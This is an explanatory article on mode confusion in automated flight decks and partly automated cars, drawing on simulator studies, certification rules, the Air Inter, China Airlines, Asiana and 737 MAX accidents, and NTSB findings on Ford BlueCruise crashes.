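Pilots might miss a label because they don't look at it or because they don't understand it. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment on the 747-400 that Boeing, NASA and university researchers designed to separate these explanations. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a one-hour simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment tracked their eyes. The flight included changes of runway, altitude and speed that required them to manage the modes. Three times, the researchers also put a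 false label on the annunciator to see whether the pilot would notice. After the flight, they tested each pilot's mental model.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, found support for both explanations. Pilots watched basic quantities such as speed and altitude much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when one changed automatically. At other times they saw a label but didn't think it through enough to understand what the aircraft would do.

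Eye-tracking alone couldn't have shown this. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that a pilot can look at an indication without understanding it, and can be aware of one without looking directly at it. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the behavioural results and the test of mental models.

Having a second pilot is less of a safeguard than it seems, because both pilots can miss the same mode change if they are both watching the altitude. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator. The monitoring pilot's attention tended to parallel that of the pilot flying, rather than shift to what that pilot had neglected.

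### What pilots can explain

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested mental models without a simulator. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which working automation had surprised a crew, and analysed 178 of the questionnaires. Every pilot got the takeoff question, and half of them got each of the others:

| Event | Pilots who gave only correct explanations |
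|---|---|
| Aircraft overshoots the line to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot selects a lower altitude during capture | 49% |
| Aircraft doesn't turn when the pilot selects a heading just after takeoff | 48% |
| Aircraft doesn't join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| Aircraft misses altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% |

The overshoot is the easiest to explain because a pilot flying by hand could make the same mistake. About half the pilots could explain the second event, the type of fault that kept the 1989 crew climbing after they had selected a lower altitude. The last two depend on calculations inside the flight management computer that pilots can't see. Mauro and colleagues conclude that understanding falls as the automation gets more complex. That is plausible, though five events are too few to rule out other differences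 between them as the cause.

Neither years of flying nor hours in automated aircraft predicted how well pilots did on the questionnaire. Experienced pilots did do better on several tasks in the 737 trainer experiment, but those tasks included habits that pilots practise on every flight, such as pressing a mode button after entering a target. Routine flying gives pilots much less practice at explaining rare events, and they can avoid the modes that cause them. Some pilots' scores may underestimate what they knew, because the questionnaire included events that might not apply to the aircraft they flew.

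### Better signals and fewer modes

Boeing tried to make mode changes more noticeable by briefly drawing a green box around each new label. Pilots still missed 30–40% of the changes, according to the Boeing research that Rosenkrans cites. Many of the missed changes were probably harmless, but a crew that misses a third of all changes can't rely on the annunciator to notice an important one.

Pilots' eyes are already busy, so Sarter and Woods suggested signalling mode changes by sound or touch. They also proposed a display that shows what the automation has done and what it will do next in its current mode. This would address the most common VNAV complaint, that pilots couldn't picture the path. The display would have to update its prediction, because a new clearance or an automatic mode change could make it wrong. Both ideas are sensible given the evidence, but Sarter and Woods did not test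 either.

Boeing researchers designed a new autopilot interface with only seven modes for the whole flight. Its labels describe what the aircraft is doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", so pilots need not remember what each mode does. This addresses the problem of labels that pilots read but don't understand. The benefit is still a prediction, because Rosenkrans reports no test comparing how pilots perform with the old and new designs.

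Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers can simplify the automation itself much, because it has to cope with a complicated environment. If they are right, an interface with seven modes could still hide many of the rules. New designs also reach pilots slowly, because airlines keep aircraft for decades. Mumaw therefore looked to training for short-term improvement.

### Training and when to switch off

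Mumaw argued that pilots learned how to operate the automation but not why it behaves as it does or when to use each mode. Boeing planned material that would explain one mode at a time, including its traps. It wanted to give pilots a mental model that was simple but complete enough to reason with.

Airlines have little time to teach every mode. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Woods and Sarter also found that when training methods improved, competition pushed airlines to shorten the course instead of teaching more. The questionnaire results suggest that pilots don't fully learn the remaining modes on the job.

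Another approach is to teach pilots what to do when they don't understand the automation. For *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008), the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of US government and industry, gathered 480 incident and accident reports and studied 50 of them closely, all involving modes or the management of speed and altitude. In each of the 50, the pilots failed to return the aircraft to its intended path promptly. The team blamed inadequate training and knowledge, and automation that didn't suit the situation.

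Its main advice is for pilots to switch to more direct control whenever the aircraft isn't doing what they want, and to fly by hand if necessary. They can work out what went wrong once the aircraft is back on its path. The great advantage of this approach is that pilots don't have to diagnose the problem correctly first.

But the pilots still have to notice the problem and know how to switch. Seven pilots in the 737 trainer did not know how to leave approach mode, and the team found that crews often made the problem worse when they changed the level of automation. A crew that disconnects the autopilot but leaves the autothrottle in an unsuitable mode may find the aircraft harder to fly. Pilots therefore need practice at switching as well as written advice in the airline's manual.

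### Human error or bad design

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team says that automation has been "very positive for safety", because it makes routine flying more precise and prevents many errors. Some designers go further and attribute the remaining accidents to the crews. Woods and Sarter quote a 1997 industry paper that blamed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" on "clear misuse of automation", and designers told them that the equipment had performed as designed.

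Woods and Sarter accept that automation has improved safety, but they object to treating the crew and the equipment as separate parts, one of which must have failed. An autopilot can follow its rules perfectly and still be hard to supervise. They also argue that crews' skill hides many design faults, since pilots learn which features to avoid and usually recover before any harm occurs.

The two positions are compatible. Even if automation prevented ten accidents for every one its interface helped cause, the interface would still be worth fixing. We can't tell from an airline's overall safety record whether its crews understand the automation's modes. The 50 incidents can't be used to estimate how often crews misunderstand them either, because the team selected incidents that involved this kind of failure.

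### What the certification rules require

The US Federal Aviation Administration sided partly with the critics in 2004, when it called crews' lack of awareness of modes and mode changes "a significant safety vulnerability". Two years later it amended rule 25.1329, which covers autopilots and related systems, for the first time since 1964. Under the guidance for the rule, as Rosenkrans summarizes it, the display should draw attention to an armed mode when it becomes active, for example by boxing and flashing the label for ten seconds. A sound may also be necessary when the autopilot nears the limit of its control, so that the pilot can take over before it disconnects.

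Rule 25.1302, which is in both the US and European standards, applies more widely, to the equipment that crews use on the flight deck. Controls and information must be clear, accessible in the time available and sufficient for the crew's tasks, and must make the crew aware of the effects of their actions. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously wherever its behaviour matters to the operation, and must allow the crew to intervene. As far as practicable, it must help the crew manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect.

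It would be hard to argue that an altitude selector is predictable if its effect depends on a hidden reference altitude. The rule is less clear about a label that is correct and visible but that a third of pilots miss. The rule sets no minimum share of pilots who must notice a label, so the manufacturer and the regulator have to judge whether such a label makes the crew aware enough.

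## Four accidents in which crews misread the automation

After a crash, investigators also have to judge whether a display made the crew aware enough, but they already know what the crew missed. The four cases here date from 1992 to 2019, and the last is a pair of crashes with a common cause. In every case, the aircraft did something its crew had not intended, and there was some sign of it in the cockpit.

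### Air Inter 148: one number with two meanings

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 on its way from Lyon to Strasbourg flew into a mountain 10.5 nautical miles from the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The autopilot was flying, and the captain had correctly worked out that the approach needed a 3.3-degree descent angle.

To get that angle, he had to put the autopilot in flight path angle mode and dial in 3.3. The same knob and window also served vertical speed mode, and a button elsewhere on the panel switched between the two:

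| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| One click of the knob | 0.1 degrees | 100 feet per minute |
| Window after 33 clicks down from zero | −3.3 | −33 |
| Resulting descent | About 800 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |

The aircraft went down at 3,300 feet per minute. The flight recorders did not store the value the captain had selected, so the French investigators drew up a tree of possible causes and eliminated as many as they could. In the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), they rated two explanations "quite probable":

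- The captain believed that the autopilot was in flight path angle mode. He had either forgotten to switch or pressed an identical button beside the knob, which changed the altitude display to metres.
- He knew that it was in vertical speed mode, but dialled "33" out of habit because that was the number in his briefing.

Only the first of these is mode confusion. The investigators considered a fault in the control panel very improbable, and the Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) states that they could not establish the reason for the descent rate with any certainty. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a later account, describes the mode error as "highly probable", which is stronger than the investigators' wording.

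The descent lasted just under a minute:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 58 | The captain starts the descent at the correct point |
| 44 | The descent rate passes 1,000 feet per minute |
| About 40 | The vertical speed reading turns amber |
| 32 | The aircraft drops below the correct path |
| 28 | The captain notices that the speed is high and extends the airbrakes |
| 18 | The aircraft is about 550 feet below the minimum height for its distance |
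| 16 | The captain remarks that they will have to watch the descent |
| 1 | An automatic voice calls "two hundred" feet |

The main flight display showed the active mode but not the selected rate or angle, even though Airbus taught crews to check their selections there. The flight director, a set of guidance bars on the same display, was centred, which normally means all is well. The autopilot was following its target accurately. The vertical speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, and beyond that the pilots had to read a two-digit number.

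The pilots had little attention to spare for any of this. They had changed their approach plan late, after ambiguous exchanges with the controller. The controller's headings then failed to line them up with the approach in time, and they were correcting the turn while extending the flaps and landing gear. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the first officer 61. They spoke little and left out many required callouts, including the check of height against distance that would have exposed the error.

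The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is about to hit terrain. France did not require one, and Air Inter had decided against it after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms. The airline had begun buying the equipment for its A320s but had not yet installed it.

Airbus later changed the window to show "−3300" in vertical speed mode. *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (Commission of Investigation, 1993) also called for the main flight display to show the selected rate or angle. Air Inter stopped pairing two pilots who were new to the A320 (Commission of Investigation, 1993, recommendations on crews).

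### China Airlines 140: pushing against the autopilot

On the night of 26 April 1994, the first officer of an Airbus A300 was flying by hand on approach to Nagoya, Japan. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles. In a go-around, a crew abandons the landing and climbs away under high power. The engines sped up, and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path.

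According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the captain realized what had happened and told the first officer to cancel the mode. The first officer then engaged the autopilot, which came on in go-around mode. The first officer kept pushing the control column forward to get back to the path.

His push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, to lower the nose. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole horizontal stabilizer, which has about three times the elevators' area, to raise the nose. Over about 30 seconds the stabilizer moved from 5.3 degrees nose-up to its limit of 12.3 degrees. The opposing force from the elevators masked the effect for a time.

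In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot. In land and go-around modes, a pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot kept control of the stabilizer no matter how hard the pilot pushed. Airbus had intended the override to protect pilots from a malfunctioning autopilot. Pressing the land button also did not cancel go-around mode, so a crew that still wanted to land had to select another mode first.

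At about 700 feet the crew disconnected the autopilot, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. As the speed fell, automatic stall protection increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over, could not hold the nose down, and tried to go around. With still more thrust, the aircraft pitched up to about 53 degrees, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

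The captain knew that the first officer had triggered the go-around lever, but the crew did not know what the autopilot was doing with the stabilizer. The stabilizer's position indicators were on the centre pedestal, outside the pilots' view when they looked ahead and hard to read in the dark. A sound warned of stabilizer movement when a pilot used the electric trim switches, but not when the autopilot moved the stabilizer. The best clues were the unusually heavy column and the first officer's trim switch, which had no effect because the autopilot was engaged.

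The operating manual warned that resisting the autopilot could put the aircraft dangerously out of trim. Crews had already resisted it in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the 1991 incident, an Airbus A310 near Moscow pitched up to about 88 degrees and went through four cycles of steep climb and dive before the crew regained control. The crew believed throughout that the autopilot was still engaged.

By June 1993 Airbus had a modification that made the autopilot disconnect if a pilot pushed firmly on the controls during a go-around above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines put it off until the flight control computers next needed repair. After the accident, French and US regulators made a modification compulsory. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also asked for an alert whenever the stabilizer moves, regardless of what is moving it.

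The FAA says the Japanese investigation focused mainly on crew error, while the trade publication FlightGlobal reported that investigators also found flaws in the design of the flight-control computers. The investigators recommended changes to address both, along with better training and coordination between pilots.

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that had stopped controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, in clear weather, a Boeing 777 hit the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying, a captain in training, had let the aircraft get too high and wanted to descend faster.

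The pilot selected Flight Level Change, a mode that climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below that, so the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In this mode, that put the autothrottle into HOLD, which leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them and does not add thrust if the speed falls.

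The pilot had not tried to switch anything off and expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed. The 777 can reactivate an inactive autothrottle when the aircraft gets too slow, but this function doesn't work in HOLD mode.

The mode annunciator showed "HOLD" for more than a minute. The crew could also see the airspeed falling on the display and the thrust levers at idle. At about 500 feet, the aircraft was descending too steeply and slowing through its target of 137 knots, which called for a go-around under the airline's rules. The crew recognized the problem at about 200 feet but began the go-around below 100 feet, too late for the engines to prevent the crash. The speed had fallen to about 103 knots.

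In its 2014 report, the NTSB blamed the crew for mishandling the descent, monitoring airspeed poorly and going around too late. It listed fatigue and inadequate training in visual approaches among the contributing factors. It also found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not adequately explained the autothrottle's complexities, which made a mode error more likely. The board called for better training on the autothrottle, a review of the 777's automatic flight controls, and research into earlier warnings of low speed.

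### The Boeing 737 MAX: a function missing from the manual

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were new Boeing 737 MAXs, which had larger engines mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s. The engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the stabilizer to lower the nose.

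MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times, but MCAS could push it down again five seconds after he stopped each time. The crew had not turned MCAS on, and no mode label showed that it was active.

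The pilots could see and hear the trim wheels turning. They could have stopped the movement with two cutout switches, as the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer required. Boeing had assumed that crews would recognize the fault as a runaway and respond within seconds. But the movement came in bursts, and the false sensor reading had also set off a stall warning and made the pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. The message that the two angle sensors disagreed did not appear because Boeing's software had mistakenly tied it to an optional display.

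This case differs from ordinary mode confusion because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pilots can often correct a false belief about a mode by studying the manual, but a MAX pilot who knew every page would still have been surprised by MCAS. MCAS was also responding to a false measurement, whereas the autopilots on the Air Inter and China Airlines flights were probably following real commands from their crews.

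After the Lion Air accident, Boeing and the FAA reminded crews of the runaway procedure, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS, but this was not enough to prevent the second crash. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches when a sensor failed on their aircraft. But the aircraft was flying very fast, with the engines still at takeoff thrust, and they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand against the air load. They restored the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

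Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash. They included the single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, and the missing information, as well as maintenance and the crew's performance. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and there was no reliable record of the installation test that should have caught the error. The crew of the previous flight had encountered the same fault but had not fully reported it. The NTSB objected that the final report on the Ethiopian crash gave too little attention to how the crew had managed the aircraft.

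Regulators grounded the MAX until late 2020 in the US, and longer elsewhere. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and can't move the stabilizer farther than pilots can counter with the control column. Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement message work on every aircraft, and pilots must now train for an MCAS failure in a simulator.

### Where the failures lay

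The main weaknesses of the machines fall in different places:

| | Input | Mode logic | Display | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Inter 148 | One knob set two quantities | Worked as designed | "−33" looked like "−3.3" | Crews learned both modes |
| China Airlines 140 | Pilot triggered a lever by accident | A firm push did not disconnect the autopilot | Stabilizer indicators out of view, warning silent | A caution in the manual, but little detail on earlier incidents |
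| Asiana 214 | Pulling the levers back had a side effect | Speed protection didn't work in HOLD | A correct but small label | Manuals and training incomplete |
| 737 MAX | No crew command involved | Relied on one sensor and acted repeatedly | No sign that MCAS was active | Left out of the manual |

A remedy for the problem in one column may not fix the problems in the others. Adding two zeros to the number in the display window makes the Air Inter error much easier to see. A clearer label would have done little for the China Airlines crew, because their trouble began after the captain had recognized the go-around. They needed an autopilot that disconnected when a pilot pushed hard on the controls.

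China Airlines 140 and Asiana 214 also show a weakness in the standard advice to take more direct control when the automation misbehaves. Both crews followed it, but only in part. The China Airlines first officer took over the elevators but left the stabilizer to the autopilot, and the Asiana pilot disconnected the autopilot but relied on the autothrottle. An Air France Boeing 747 had a similar accident at Tahiti in September 1993, when its automation began a go-around and the pilot held the throttles back by hand to land anyway. One lever slipped from his grip and moved to full thrust, and the aircraft swerved off the runway into a lagoon, though everyone on board survived.

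### Hindsight

The timeline of the Air Inter descent makes the crew look careless because it includes only the events that turned out to matter. During the same minute, the pilots were also watching their heading and their distance from the approach line, lowering the landing gear and talking to the controller, with no indication of which reading they needed to look at.

The captain looked at the main flight display 28 seconds before impact, saw that the aircraft was too fast, and extended the airbrakes. The vertical speed reading on the same screen was amber. The Commission of Investigation explained that people easily notice what fits their picture of a situation and can overlook strong signals that contradict it. He probably believed that the autopilot was flying a normal descent and saw the high speed as something to correct rather than a sign of a steep dive. Even a clearly visible indication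 is a poor warning if it works only for someone who already suspects the problem. The investigators acknowledged in their report that they understood the events differently from the people who had lived through them.

Hindsight also affects how we judge organizations. China Airlines' decision to postpone the autopilot modification looks more reckless now than it would have at the time, because the bulletin the airline received cited operational benefits and passenger comfort. The investigators also found that Airbus's summaries of the earlier incidents lacked the detail airlines needed to understand the danger.

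One crew's misreading of a display doesn't prove that the display was inadequate, either. The French investigators wrote that A320 crews usually caught this kind of mode error quickly, and they could not show that the panel's layout had caused the crash. Better evidence comes from crews who faced the same situation without knowing what was coming, including those who landed safely. From incident reports, the investigators estimated that A320 crews failed for some time to notice such an error about once in every 100,000 flying hours. The world's A320s had flown 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, so that rate implies about 14 cases, and the investigators expected reports to understate the true number. Together with the simulator studies in which pilots missed correctly displayed mode changes, this is much stronger evidence against the display than the accident alone.

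The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. Their flight shows that pilots could stop MCAS without knowing it existed. But they had a third pilot in the cockpit, who was free to watch while the other two flew, so it is weaker evidence of what a crew of two would notice.

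## Mode confusion in partly automated cars

Drivers can lose track of a car's modes just as pilots lose track of an autopilot's, but most drivers get no training on a new model before driving it. A car's mode can also determine whether the driver has to watch the road.

### What the driver must do at each level

SAE International, an engineering standards organization, sorts driving automation into six levels:

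| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or briefly intervenes | Drive |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Control the other and watch the road |
| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | Watch the road constantly and step in without being asked |
| 3 | Drives under stated conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under stated conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing while the system is driving |
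| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The driver's duty changes most between Levels 2 and 3. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rules for Level 2 systems, explains why. A Level 2 system may encounter situations it can't handle, so the driver stays responsible throughout. From Level 3 up, the system must handle everything that can reasonably be expected under its stated conditions, so drivers may turn their attention to something else.

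The levels describe what a system is doing, so one car can pass through several in a single trip. A driver can't tell Level 2 from Level 3 by watching the car, because in both the wheel turns by itself and the car keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead.

### Two modes under one name

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system with two modes that ask different things of the driver's hands. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the version in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E:

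| | Hands-required mode | Hands-free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road | Any | Highways that Ford has approved |
| Driver's hands | On the wheel | May be off the wheel |
| Driver's eyes | On the road | On the road |
| What the car checks | Force on the wheel, and gaze | Gaze |
| Top speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |

The instrument panel has a separate icon for each mode, but the car steers itself in both. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the car switches to hands-required mode. This is an indirect mode change, since a driver who speeds up to pass a truck is not trying to change modes. A driver who misses the new icon and keeps their hands in their lap gets a visual warning after 15 seconds, when the car has travelled more than 500 metres.

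A worse mistake would be to think that "hands-free" means "eyes-free" and so treat a Level 2 system as Level 3. BlueCruise is part of a package called Co-Pilot360, a name that may encourage this mistake. A human copilot can take over the flying, but the driver must always supervise BlueCruise.

### When only the steering drops out

A Level 2 system becomes Level 1 if it stops steering but keeps controlling the speed. Suppose that a car is doing 70 mph on a straight highway when the paint on one side of the lane wears thin. The car can no longer locate the lane and stops steering, but the cruise control doesn't need the paint and carries on. With a badly designed interface, the driver's experience might be:

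| Moment | What the driver sees | What the driver feels | What the driver must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering support stops | A small wheel symbol turns grey, while the set speed stays lit | A slightly looser wheel, or nothing if their hands are off it | The car is now at Level 1 |
| The road stays straight | The car is still in its lane | Steady speed | Nothing is holding the car in the lane |
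| A bend begins | The lane line moves closer | No pull into the bend | They must steer immediately |

The driver has little time at the bend. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 12-foot lane has about 0.88 metres to spare on each side. If it goes straight on while the road curves with radius *R*, then after *t* seconds at speed *v* it has left the centre of the lane by about

d = (vt)² / 2R

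At 70 mph, on a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, it reaches the line in 1.3 seconds.

The mistake is more likely because the cruise control is still working. If the car had lost both functions, it would have slowed down, and the driver would have felt it. Drivers in a simulator have missed a silent failure of the automation and ended up on the hard shoulder.

UNECE's regulation requires the system to notify the driver immediately when it detects that it has gone beyond its limits. If a front tyre then starts to cross the line, the system must keep helping with the steering as far as it can and warn the driver visually and with a sound or vibration. The early notice matters more, because in the example the tyre reaches the line only 1.3 seconds into the bend. The system can't give notice of limits it doesn't detect, and for those the manufacturer has to convince the approval authority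 that the system is still safe.

Drivers can also switch off half of the system themselves. Under the same regulation, braking harder than the system does cancels speed control until the driver turns it back on. Pressing the accelerator only interrupts speed control, which resumes automatically when the driver releases the pedal. The cruise control in Degani's exit ramp example did the same, but a car approved under Regulation 171 has to display whether the system is active, so the driver doesn't have to remember.

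### Experiments on mode awareness

How drivers select modes affects how often they mistake which mode the car is in. One driving-simulator experiment compared two interfaces for a car with automation Levels 0 to 3. A stepwise interface moved the car up or down one level at a time, and an independent one had separate controls for speed and steering. Participants responded to events on the road, which could change the mode, and then said which mode they thought the car was in. They were wrong twice as often with the stepwise interface, and visual feedback reduced the errors.

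A likely reason is that each independent control matches something the car does, so a driver who has lost automated steering has one control to think about. With the stepwise interface, the driver has to remember what each level includes. "Twice as often" could mean 20% against 10% or 2% against 1%, which affects how much the result matters in practice. Asking drivers about the mode also reminds them to think about it, so they may do worse on an ordinary trip.

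Another simulator experiment tested coloured lights as a remedy, placing them in the steering wheel, below the windscreen and in the footwell of a car that could operate at Levels 0, 2 and 3. The steering-wheel lights worked well for brief signals, and those below the windscreen worked well for information that had to stay on. The footwell lights did little or nothing. This makes sense because a driver watching the road can see the first two out of the corner of an eye. Lights show that something has changed better than they explain what the driver must now do, so they don't help much if the driver misunderstands the mode.

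Fjollë Novakazi reports that kind of misunderstanding among sixteen people who drove a car with Level 2 and Level 3 modes on a real highway. The car was a "Wizard-of-Oz" vehicle, in which a hidden person does the work of the automation. Participants tried two interfaces, thought aloud as they drove and gave long interviews afterwards. With both interfaces, they left out necessary actions, took wrong ones and confused the modes. In a similar trial, also of sixteen people, drivers accidentally switched off Level 2 and were unsure which mode they were in after leaving Level 3.

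Novakazi concludes that participants' prior beliefs about the automation were a major cause of these errors. Sixteen participants are too few to show how common the errors are, but interviews are a good way to find out why they happen. If the conclusion is right, redesigning the display will solve only part of the problem.

*Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025) points out that studies often infer mode confusion from behaviour that doesn't suit the current mode, but that such behaviour can have other causes. For example, a driver who looks at a phone in Level 2 may believe the car is in Level 3, or may know that it isn't. The paper recommends combining several measures. The simulator experiment with the two interfaces avoided this problem by asking people directly.

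### A gear lever that springs back

Mode confusion can occur without advanced automation. In 2016, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 811,000 Dodge Chargers, Chrysler 300s and Jeep Grand Cherokees because drivers were getting out without putting the car in Park. The *ODI Resume* (2016) that closed the investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes how this happened.

The gear selector looked like an ordinary lever but worked like a joystick. The driver pushed it towards a gear and let go, and it sprang back to the centre. An ordinary lever stays in Park, so a driver can see and feel that the car is parked. This selector felt the same in every gear, so the driver had to check a letter on the knob or the instrument display.

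A driver could then misread each of the next few steps:

| What the driver does | What the driver notices | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the lever towards Park | The lever moves and springs back | Stays out of Park |
| Presses the stop button | Often nothing, because the engine idles quietly | Keeps the engine running because it is not in Park |
| Opens the door | A chime and a message | Stays out of Park with the engine running |
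| Gets out | The car starts to roll | Rolls |

Fiat Chrysler had designed the engine to keep running if the driver pressed the stop button without selecting Park, as a reminder to select it, but some drivers assumed that the button had turned the engine off. Others had meant to leave the engine idling in Park. The gearbox could also go into Neutral if the driver tried to select Park above about 1 mph.

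NHTSA counted 686 complaints, 266 crashes and 68 injuries, and knew of a death in California in June 2016 that might have been connected. It found that drivers made more mistakes with this lever than with others. It also found that the design appeared to break several basic guidelines, including that controls should work as people expect and that the most safety-critical operations should be the easiest.

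In a chronology of the recall, FCA US (2018), Fiat Chrysler's American arm, blamed the rolling cars on "the driver's decision" to get out without confirming that the car was in Park and without setting the parking brake. It added that neither it nor the regulator had found a mechanical or electronic fault in the selector. Both statements can be true even if the control was badly designed. Drivers could read the letter P, so the interface contained enough information. But the lever no longer provided the cue that drivers were used to relying on, and a high rate of the same error among people who had parked cars for years points to the design.

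On later models, Fiat Chrysler went back to a lever that stays in the chosen position. For cars already on the road, it wrote software to keep the car from rolling away even if the driver is wrong about the gear. The software selects Park automatically if the car is almost stationary and the driver either presses the stop button or unbuckles the seat belt and opens the door with no foot on the brake.

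The spring-back action was probably not the only cause. NHTSA later investigated 43 similar incidents, including 25 alleged crashes, in Ram trucks and Dodge Durangos with an electronic rotary selector.

### Crashes in which the driver knew the mode

Drivers who left those cars were wrong about which mode the car was in. The NTSB's evidence points to a different problem in two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise in early 2024, although they look similar at first.

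In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a car stopped in the centre lane at about 75 mph, killing the other car's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or steered. The Ford's driver told police at the scene that BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, had been on. Earlier in the trip, the car had twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and shown an alert, and both times he put force on the wheel within two seconds. This is good evidence that he understood the difference between the modes.

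The driver wasn't watching the road enough. In the last five seconds he looked back and forth between the windscreen and the centre screen, which was probably showing him the way to a charging station. He looked ahead three times, for a total of no more than 0.4 seconds. The car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but its camera system rated him attentive until the end and gave no warning in the final five seconds. The system sounded an alert only after five unbroken seconds of looking away, and a glance ahead of 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

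He may also have misunderstood what BlueCruise could do. To avoid false alarms and needless braking, Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was going faster than 65 mph. The owner's manual didn't mention this, so a driver could know the mode, read the whole manual and still expect the car to slow down. Ford said it wouldn't expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to react reliably in such conditions.

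The three problems call for different remedies:

| Problem | What it looks like in a Level 2 car | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | The driver thinks the car is steering when it isn't | A clearer signal, or a safe response to the mistake |
| Wrong belief about a mode | The driver knows the system is on but expects it to stop for a parked car | A better explanation, or a more capable system |
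| Inattention | The driver knows the mode and its limits but looks at a screen | Better monitoring of the driver |

They can occur together, and trust in a system that nearly always works can lead to the last two. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was distraction due to overreliance on the automation. It found the same overreliance in the second crash, in Philadelphia, where a Mach-E going 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone killed two people beside their stopped cars. That driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using a phone. The camera couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the line of sight to the road.

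The board asked Ford to make the system notice many short glances away and recognize when a driver is looking at a phone. It asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in every new car with Level 2 automation, and to require these cars to record when the system is on and what alerts it gives. Investigators use such records to tell whether a driver was confused or inattentive. In San Antonio, one of the car's modules had saved nothing about the crash. NHTSA's defects office has opened its own investigation, according to the trade publication WardsAuto.

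### What the UN regulations require

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, but the UN's vehicle regulations do set rules, which many other countries apply. Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function:

| | Regulation 171, original version | Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's duty | Watch the road throughout | Be ready to take over on request |
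| Mode indication | Show whether the system is active or on standby, in a way that nobody could mistake for automated driving | Show that the car is driving itself, with a signal visible at the edge of the driver's view |
| Monitoring | Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road | Driver in the seat, belted and showing recent signs of being available, such as blinking or moving |
| If the driver doesn't respond | Warn, then bring the car to a stop | Ask the driver to take over, then bring the car to a stop |

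Under the original Regulation 171, the car must request that the driver look back at the road no more than five seconds after they look away. It must make the request more insistent within another three seconds, and tell the driver to take direct control within five more. If the driver still does nothing, the car must begin stopping no later than 18 seconds after they looked away. The first request to put hands back on the wheel comes after five seconds with hands off, or up to ten if the driver is watching the road.

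Like Ford's system, the regulation can count a glance of 0.2 seconds as a return to the road. But it requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away, which Ford's system failed to do in San Antonio. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away, so a driver who studies the mode display for too long will set off a warning. This is another reason to put mode signals where a driver can see them without looking down.

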